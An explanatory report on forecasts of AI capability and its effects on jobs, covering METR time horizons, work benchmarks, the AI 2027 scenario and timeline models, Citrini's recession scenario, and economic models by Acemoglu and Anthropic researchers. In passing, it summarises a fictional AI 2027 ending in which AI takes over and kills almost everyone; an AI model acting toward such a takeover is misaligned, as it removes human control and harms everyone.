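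Employers also need AI to succeed more than half the time. If the 80% horizon is still a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's would be about 7 to 10 hours. The 80% horizon would then reach 167 hours 2 to 2.6 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or about seven to nine months later at the recent pace. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the curve holds at the extremes, the 99% horizon would be only about 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

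AI needs to be more reliable in jobs where mistakes are harder to spot. A program that fails its tests does little harm because the AI can try again, but an error in a contract may go unnoticed until there is a lawsuit.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a definition of success that a computer can check, whereas an office worker often has to find out what the client wants. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But AI improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which is a reason to expect messiness to delay it rather than stop it permanently.

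METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this is hard to score, so developers can't train AI on it as easily as on mathematics or code.

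Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between tests and real work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI with estimated METR horizons for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent pace OpenAI's internal horizon would take about a year and a half to reach the METR estimate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. At that slower rate, the delay would be longer.

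The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks, and because some requests from staff may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the AI look worse. But the research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion after trying six models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

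### Tests of a wider range of work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output. Working professionals supplied 30 tasks for each occupation, and other professionals grade the AI's work against a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's just under half the time. By December 2025, a newer model, GPT-5.2, had reached about 71%.

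These scores don't show that AI is close to automating whole jobs, because GDPval tests single pieces of work with the instructions already written and covers fewer than 5% of occupations. Wan and colleagues tried to cover all 1,016 occupations in the government's classification by having an AI model play the worker and estimate how much time a chatbot would save at each step. In 47% of occupations, the simulation estimated that a chatbot could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks, though simulated workers are weaker evidence than real ones. The finding about adoption may be more useful. People were making little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where the simulation predicted large savings. Apart from things chatbots can't do, such as physical work, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' closed software systems.

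The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because it uses whole projects. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the AI's version at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, and nearly all of that increase came after March 2026.

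GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in Anthropic's November results. Most of the projects took a freelancer less than a working week, and METR's trend implies that GPT-6 Astra would have at least a 50% chance of success on software tasks of that length. A long horizon on software therefore overstates what a model can do on mixed freelance work. But if progress on these projects continues at roughly the pace since March, the best agents will match professionals on most of them during 2027. That would be strong evidence for the capability date, though clients would still have to decide whether to hand over the work.

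### The MIT study of work tasks

The broadest test with human judges comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote realistic examples of each of more than 6,000 tasks in the US Department of Labor's occupational database. They then had 41 AI models attempt them and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. A rating of 7 out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant that it was better.

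Across all the models, 60% of answers were acceptable, about 50% were at least average and 27% were better than average. The models did worst on legal tasks, where about 50% of answers were acceptable. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable answers rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

METR's results suggest that, within a year or two, AI goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues found more gradual improvement. In their data, making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. In METR's data, success falls about four times as steeply with length. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that METR's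 tasks are mostly programming and research problems with definite answers, while theirs come from nearly every kind of office work.

The MIT data also show how a doubling time can mislead. By METR's method, the models' horizon in the MIT study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's own trend, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When success barely depends on task length, a small improvement in success rates lengthens the horizon a lot. At an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon never exceeded about five minutes. For these reasons, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates.

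They project that by 2030 AI will produce acceptable work 88–97% of the time on most of these tasks. Extending the same trend to the end of 2027 gives a success rate of about 84% on tasks that take an hour and a half. A person would still need to fix or redo about one answer in six, which suggests that offices would use AI heavily by then but still need staff.

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Calling it an upper bound may underrate the risk of faster progress. The newest models they tested are from 2025, and the Remote Labor Index shows how much changed in 2026. Their test was also easier than a job in some ways. The prompt contained all the information needed, answers were limited to 700 words, and the AI didn't have to open a file, use other software or deal with a colleague.

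### Whether better scores make people faster

AI can do well on tests and still slow down experts who know the code they are working on. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster. The best models at the time had time horizons of about an hour, so they could finish many hour-long tasks on their own.

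In a follow-up trial, more recent models did speed developers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but the trial could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least, so the true gain was likely larger than the data showed. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any single task a poor measure of output.

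Without a reliable trial, the remaining evidence comes mostly from AI companies. Forecasting AI Futures reports that in an informal poll of 130 Anthropic staff, the average respondent said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The first METR trial is a good reason to distrust such answers. Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double the pace of its overall research, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on scarce computers. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports.

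Even that would be a best case for the wider economy. Much of Anthropic's work is programming, its staff know the tools better than almost anyone, and it can adopt new technology without the years of delay that many firms face. An insurance company that bought the same model on the same day would probably gain much less from it in the first year.

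## Detailed scenarios and the timeline models behind them

A trend line can suggest when AI will be able to do a job, but not how companies, workers and governments will respond. Some forecasters try to work that out by writing a scenario, a story in which each event leads to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known one. It follows a fictional AI company through 2027 and then splits into two endings. In one of them, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his team, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecasts several times since.

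AI 2027 is a scenario written one period at a time, by asking at each step what would happen next. It was restarted many times, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It argues that writing out the whole picture raises questions that a date alone doesn't, and that concrete predictions let people check later who was right.

### Why a scenario is not a median forecast

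Adding events to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true, because every event has to happen. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will also tend to predict too short a timeline, because a step that will most likely take four months can't take much less but could take years. If a scenario has five such steps in sequence, each most likely to take four months but taking eight on average, the writer will predict 20 months when the average is 40.

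The forecasts behind *AI 2027* were lopsided in this way. They were for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. The forecasters' most likely years for it ranged from 2027 to 2028, and their medians from 2028 to 2030. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. This means that when they published *AI 2027*, they already thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

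### What happens to jobs in *AI 2027*

In the story, a company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can write code for AI research. Better coding speeds up the research, and the research produces models that can do other office work too. The story measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that in one week the company improves its algorithms as much as it would in a week and a half without AI. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

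The timing depends heavily on this feedback. The authors estimated that human researchers alone would need about 3.5 years (42 months) to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which outdoes people at all of AI research. They assumed that the multiplier would rise exponentially from 5 to 25 along the way, which gives:

42 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 4 months

If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same step would take more than eight months. With no help from AI, a superhuman coder built in March 2027 would not lead to a superhuman researcher until late 2030.

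| Date in the story | What AI can do | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain sells a cheap model that can do everything a computer science degree teaches | Turmoil for junior software engineers; high pay for people who can manage teams of AIs |
| March 2027 | An unreleased model becomes a superhuman coder | OpenBrain keeps its engineers to manage the AI |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain sells a cheap model that is better than its typical employee | Hiring of new programmers nearly stops; consultants on AI do well |
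| October 2027 | An unreleased model surpasses people at AI research | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment is up one percentage point in a year |
| Mid-2028, in the ending where AI takes over | OpenBrain releases a superintelligent model | People lose their jobs, but AI manages the transition so well that they are happy to be replaced |

A rise of one percentage point is small for a story so closely associated with mass unemployment. It amounts to about 1.7 million people and would take today's unemployment rate from 4% to 5%, the level in Anthropic's "baseline economy". The authors note that this is well within the historic range and that economists in the story still disagree about AI's effects.

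It is also hard to reconcile with AI doing a quarter of remote jobs. If a fifth of US jobs were remote, a quarter of those would be about 8 million jobs. Most of the people who did that work must therefore have kept their jobs with new duties, found other work or stopped looking. *AI 2027* mentions that AI creates some new jobs but doesn't estimate how many. It describes how AI research might speed up in much more detail than what happens to the workers AI replaces.

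### How the models turn progress into a date

The team's original model extended METR's time horizons, but assumed that progress would speed up. It started with a horizon of 30 minutes and required an 80% horizon of a bit more than a year. The first doubling took four months and each later one took 15% less time than the one before, so:

time for n doublings = 4 × (1 − 0.85^n) ÷ 0.15 months

Getting from 30 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 12 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that would take four years. With the speedup, it takes about 23 months. Counting from April 2025, that ends in March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives.

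The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this model at length, and its formula does behave strangely. All the doublings together, however many there are, take at most 27 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in the summer of 2027. The starting horizon therefore hardly matters. If AI had begun with a horizon of 15 seconds instead of 30 minutes, the model's superhuman coder would have arrived only two and a half months later.

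The forecasters had reasons to expect some speedup. For people, a two-month task isn't much harder than a one-month task, whereas going from one day to two is a bigger jump. AI would also be doing part of the research by then. These reasons support shorter doubling times, but they don't show that each doubling should be 15% shorter than the last.

In December 2025 the team replaced this with the AI Futures Model. It forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. The model works roughly as follows:

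1. Combine the computing power used to train an AI and the efficiency of the training methods into one quantity, "effective compute".
2. Use past models to estimate how time horizons grow with effective compute.
3. Choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and read off the effective compute it requires.
4. Simulate how fast effective compute will grow, given the supply of chips and researchers and the help that AI gives those researchers.
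5. Repeat with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

The simulation continues past the Automated Coder to AI with "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. It then moves to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally to superintelligence.

### How the forecasts have moved

The new model's first forecast for the automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's. Each revision since then has moved the date earlier.

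| Forecast made | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 to 2030, depending on the author |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Eli Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for all the authors |

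The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that cut alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

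By August the team had grown unhappy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other methods. One fits the leading AI company's revenue to a general index of AI capability and guesses what revenue it would have on reaching the milestone. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 is no gain at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

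months to go = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in about May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. The figure of 4 from the poll of Anthropic's staff would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR trial, would push it back to spring 2030.

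All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before choosing his inputs. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He gave a 20% chance that it would not arrive before 2035.

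The team's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the team later raised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. By the team's own estimate, uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was at only 17% of the predicted level, and it drives the events in the scenario. A team member replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is good evidence of AI's commercial value, but it doesn't show that AI was speeding up research.

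### The November 2026 revision

In November, METR's redacted study of Anthropic provided better evidence on research speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

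All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and a later date if they also require slower progress in May 2026.

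There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this revision. If a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen within three months, either the model or the new measurement is wrong. The authors trusted the measurement but kept using the model. Outsiders can't check the measurement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The authors published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

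The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and says much of the new evidence shouldn't have surprised anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. The team's median forecast for when coding will be automated has moved years earlier since the start of 2026, and another year of data could easily move it again in either direction.

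### From an Automated Coder to lost jobs

An Automated Coder could not cause mass unemployment by replacing programmers alone. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers. If all of them lost their jobs and kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by about one percentage point. Wider job losses would require AI that can do many other kinds of office work, a company willing to sell it for less than a salary, and employers ready to use it.

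In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain takes four months to go from a superhuman coder to selling a cheap remote worker. Three months later, unemployment has risen by a percentage point, and general job losses come in 2028. OpenBrain deliberately delays the sale, holding back its best models partly because they are dangerous and partly to use them for research. Officials in the story think this gives them time before any job losses. Real AI companies face a similar choice, since a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments at the same time.

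Job losses can start before there is an Automated Coder, though. A call center can replace staff with a model that is no use for AI research, and firms are still learning to use the models they already have. The date of the Automated Coder is therefore much more useful for predicting when capability might jump suddenly than when gradual displacement might start.

Even the November forecast implies only a small rise in unemployment in 2027. Suppose AI that can do all white-collar work arrives on October 1, 2027, and employers immediately start displacing workers at a rate of 10.2 million a year. If job searches averaged a year, this would eventually bring unemployment to 10%, but by the end of December it would be only about 5.3%.

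### Citrini's 2028 crisis

The research firm Citrini published a much gloomier scenario for workers in February 2026. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is written as if from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2%. In the scenario, a first wave of layoffs begins in early 2026. By 2027, AI agents write all computer code and handle weeks-long research projects, and by the middle of the year the economy is in recession (Euronews, 2026).

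The crisis worsens because each round of layoffs leads to another. Companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Many take lower-paid or manual jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Other companies then sell less and cut costs by replacing more staff with AI. AI creates some jobs, such as for safety researchers and infrastructure technicians, but it makes many more obsolete, and the new jobs pay a fraction of what the old ones did.

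Stocks fell after Citrini published the piece, and Gizmodo's *An AI Thought Experiment on Substack Is Sending The Stock Market Spiraling* blamed it for the drop. The reaction suggests that investors were already nervous about AI, but it isn't separate evidence that the crisis will happen, because a thought experiment contains no new data about jobs.

Whether job losses from the loop level off or keep growing depends on how many further layoffs each layoff causes. Suppose AI displaces a million workers, their reduced spending leads to another half a million layoffs, those lead to a quarter of a million more, and so on. The total would level off near two million. For it to keep growing, each round would have to cause at least as many layoffs as the one before, or AI would have to keep displacing more workers.

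The main economic objection to Citrini's scenario is that someone can still spend the money companies save on wages. Customers can buy more if companies cut prices, and shareholders can spend or invest whatever companies keep as profit. Citrini describes a "ghost GDP" of output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But output needs buyers unless it piles up unsold, so it can't boom for long while total spending collapses.

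This objection is strongest against the claim that nothing could stop a collapse. It doesn't rule out a recession. Wealthy shareholders spend a smaller part of each extra dollar than office workers do, and falling prices don't reduce the mortgage payment of someone whose salary has halved. The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates and Congress could send people money, but both might act too late.

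Citrini's timing is also extreme. Unemployment would have to rise 6.2 points in 19 months, from 4.0% in November 2026, whereas it rose five points in 22 months in the Great Recession. Yet the AI in Citrini's scenario is far less capable than in *AI 2027*, where unemployment barely changes in 2027 even though AI surpasses the best human researchers. The two scenarios differ mainly in their assumptions about spending and new jobs, so knowing when AI will reach a given capability wouldn't be enough to determine which is more accurate.

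Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has also laid out three scenarios for AI and the labor market. In the first, firms adopt AI gradually, and although some workers lose their jobs, most have time to adapt. In the second, AI improves so quickly that the economy booms while layoffs spread and many people can no longer find work. In the third, AI progress stalls, a possibility that neither *AI 2027* nor Citrini's story allows for. A stall could raise unemployment in 2027, even without AI having replaced anyone, if disappointed companies stopped building data centers.

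## Economic models of what AI would do to jobs and growth

*AI 2027* and Citrini's crisis scenario rest on guesses about how many jobs would disappear, how much more the economy would produce and where displaced workers would go. Economists try to calculate all of these together. Most of their models of AI share a basic structure, so when their results differ widely, the cause is usually different input numbers.

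### How a task-based model works

A task-based model treats the economy as a list of tasks. For each task, employers use either a person or capital (machines, software and AI), whichever costs less. AI can change that choice by making the person faster or by doing the task alone at a lower cost.

Anthropic's web page *What will our economic future look like?*, which lets readers try such a model, uses a nurse's job as an example. AI might take over recording vital signs and ordering supplies, but the nurse might also gain a task that didn't exist before, such as checking a care plan that AI has proposed.

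Automation reduces the work available to people, but two other effects increase it. Automation lowers costs and therefore prices, so customers buy more, and people do some of the extra work. New technology also creates new tasks for people. Whether people end up with more or less work depends on the size of each effect.

A technology can displace many workers while saving very little money. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to review a contract and AI can do it for $95. The client saves $5, but the lawyer loses $100. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this a "so-so" technology, good enough to replace people but not to make anyone much richer. So AI could displace many workers even if forecasts of small productivity gains are right.

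### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made the best-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity earlier that year, in the working paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's size:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

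Acemoglu filled in the formula for a ten-year period:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI.
2. AI will be worth its cost within ten years for about 23% of these. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On those tasks, AI cuts labor costs by 27%. This is the average from two experiments, one with customer support agents (14%) and one with people doing professional writing (40%).
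4. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, would therefore be at most 0.66% higher after ten years. It normally grows by about 1% a year, so that gain equals about eight months of normal growth. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected smaller savings on work that depends heavily on context and has no clear measure of success.

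The multiplication is hard to dispute, but the inputs are not. Changing them one at a time has a large effect:

| Assumption | Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI is worth its cost for every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The saving on each task also doubles | 20% | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| AI can also do half of all tasks | 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% |

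The last answer is about 22 times the first. (The formula is only approximate for gains this large.)

Acemoglu's inputs are probably too low now. Both experiments used AI from before GPT-4, and the best agents now often finish software tasks that take a person a day or more. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often requires a company to install cameras and train its own system, whereas a law firm can start using a language model by buying a subscription. But the formula also depends on the average saving across all the affected tasks, including the time people spend checking AI's work, and nobody has measured that for the whole economy.

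Even with Acemoglu's inputs, job losses could be larger than the productivity figure suggests. If AI fully automated 4.6% of tasks, it would do the work of about 7.5 million Americans. Spread over ten years, that would displace 750,000 workers a year, enough to raise unemployment by 0.2 percentage points if they took six months to find new jobs, or 0.4 points if they took a year. If the same losses came within a year or two, they would be very noticeable, though the productivity gain would still be 0.66%.

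### What Acemoglu and his critics have said since

In April 2026 Acemoglu rejected Amodei's and Altman's predictions of widespread automation in the next few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In May he told MIT Technology Review that his view had changed little in two years, pointing out that studies had not yet found a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs, Digital Today reported.

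Acemoglu said in June that really large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", according to Fortune (2026). He doubts that AGI is near because current models can't sense the mood of a group or make unexpected connections between fields, and they fail where human judgment matters most. Amodei and Acemoglu therefore disagree less about economics than their forecasts suggest. If Acemoglu believed that powerful AI was a year or two away, his formula would give a much higher estimate.

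*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why Acemoglu's estimate is so far below those of many other economists. Part of the reason is that he left out the possibility that AI could create valuable new tasks or speed up science, and he did not expect either to have a large effect within ten years. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to defend now that AI appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic. Even so, better AI doesn't raise productivity elsewhere until firms use it.

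In July 2026 Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in an open letter that urged policymakers to prepare for an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Someone can sign such a letter and still think the transformation is unlikely to come soon.

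### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues published a model that, unlike Acemoglu's formula, gives an unemployment rate. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, they describe three possible versions of the US economy at the start of 2030. They call these scenarios rather than predictions, attach no probabilities to them and say none can be ruled out.

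The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how hard it is for displaced workers to adapt:

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: how often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Autonomy: share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
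| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Time for a displaced worker to find a job in a new occupation | About 3 months | About 6 months | About 13 months |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, that AI affected 14% of tasks and that people used it for 10% of the work on those tasks. The 14% comes from records of what people use Claude for. The 10% is a judgment based on a Census Bureau survey of firms, because firms that use AI typically use it for only a few tasks. Most of the 2030 values are assumptions, though the modest scenario's figure for new tasks has some historical basis. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 but appeared only about half as fast from 1987 to 2017.

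In the substantial scenario, AI raises unemployment as follows:

1. AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks and people use it for 40% of the work on them, so AI is involved in 12% of all work, up from 1.4% in mid-2026.
2. AI does three quarters of that alone, or 9% of all work. New tasks replace a quarter of what people lose, which leaves them with about 7% less to do.
3. All of the lost work is knowledge work. Employers could keep more knowledge workers if pay fell, but in the model pay closes only half of the gap each year. Employers therefore stop replacing people who quit, and then lay off others.
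4. The economy grows, and it needs more electricians, carers and drivers. Employers in those occupations advertise jobs, but not all at once.
5. Displaced knowledge workers look for these jobs but are much less likely to get them than people with experience. Unemployment rises because employers lay off knowledge workers faster than other occupations can absorb them.

The outcomes range from barely noticeable to worse than the Great Recession:

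| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, people who began in knowledge work | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
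| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The substantial scenario is close to the productivity forecasts that Goldman Sachs and McKinsey published in 2023. Growth would be faster than in any year of the 1990s technology boom, but unemployment would be below the 5% in Anthropic's "baseline economy". The labor share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. AI could therefore shift income from workers to owners of capital long before it causes mass unemployment.

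Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10–20% unemployment, with about 14 million more people unemployed than there would be without AI. It assumes that AI's share of all work rises about 21-fold in three and a half years and that AI creates no new tasks for people. Workers as a group would earn about as much as they would without AI, so almost all the GDP gain would go to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

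Unemployment in the extreme scenario also depends heavily on how quickly wages fall. If knowledge workers' wages adjust immediately, overall unemployment is only 3.1%, but those wages are 42% lower than they would be without AI. If wages hardly adjust, unemployment reaches 15.2%. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the unemployment rate alone is not a good measure of disruption.

The paper's readings for mid-2026 also make Acemoglu's estimate look low. In the same kind of formula, they give a productivity gain of about 0.25–0.4% so far, roughly half of what he expected over ten years. This is weak evidence because the saving on each task is still partly assumed, but it suggests that even the modest scenario, which is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, may be too cautious.

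### What the public's expectations imply

The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents said which of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, AI would be able to do as well as a skilled professional. They then answered questions about adoption, autonomy, productivity and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs.

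The median respondent expected AI to be capable of six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. About half of that use would be automation, and a displaced worker would take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Running each person's answers through the model gave median results of GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, almost exactly the same as in the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely. Of the respondents, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, while 40% thought AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery. Anthropic reports that about 10% gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

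The survey didn't ask about unemployment, so these results are not the public's forecasts of it. They also depend on the method used to convert the list of tasks into a share of the economy. By that method, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. But when knowledge workers were asked about their own jobs, the median answer was 27% of their working hours. Using the lower figure would put AI capability below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how easily AI could do their own work, or they may know about parts of it that a list of eight tasks leaves out.

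### What the scenarios leave out

The model's largest omission is consumer spending. In Citrini's scenario, people who lose their jobs buy less, which leads to more layoffs. Korinek and colleagues calculate output only from what the economy can produce, so their model can't generate this spiral. Nolan makes the same criticism. The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, government responses, catastrophes caused by AI and rapid progress in robotics. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centers.

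Several of these omissions probably make the projected unemployment too low. Weak spending would eliminate more jobs, and better robots could take the manual work that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. But other omitted factors would help workers. Congress could pay for retraining or send people money, and building data centers creates jobs in the meantime.

The model also divides all workers into just two groups, and everyone within a group earns the same wage. It counts 62% of workers as knowledge workers, including nurses, teachers and cashiers. The paper puts programmers and nurses together in the group that loses jobs, although Anthropic suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which understates the cost of starting again.

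Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on an early draft, and Anthropic lists the criticisms it hasn't yet addressed. Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

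The question about exposed occupations matters most for jobs. The paper assumes that if a task becomes 10% cheaper, customers buy only about 5% more of it, so people have less work to do. It acknowledges that estimates of this response range widely, including some high enough that firms would hire more people instead.

### Bottlenecks and runaway growth

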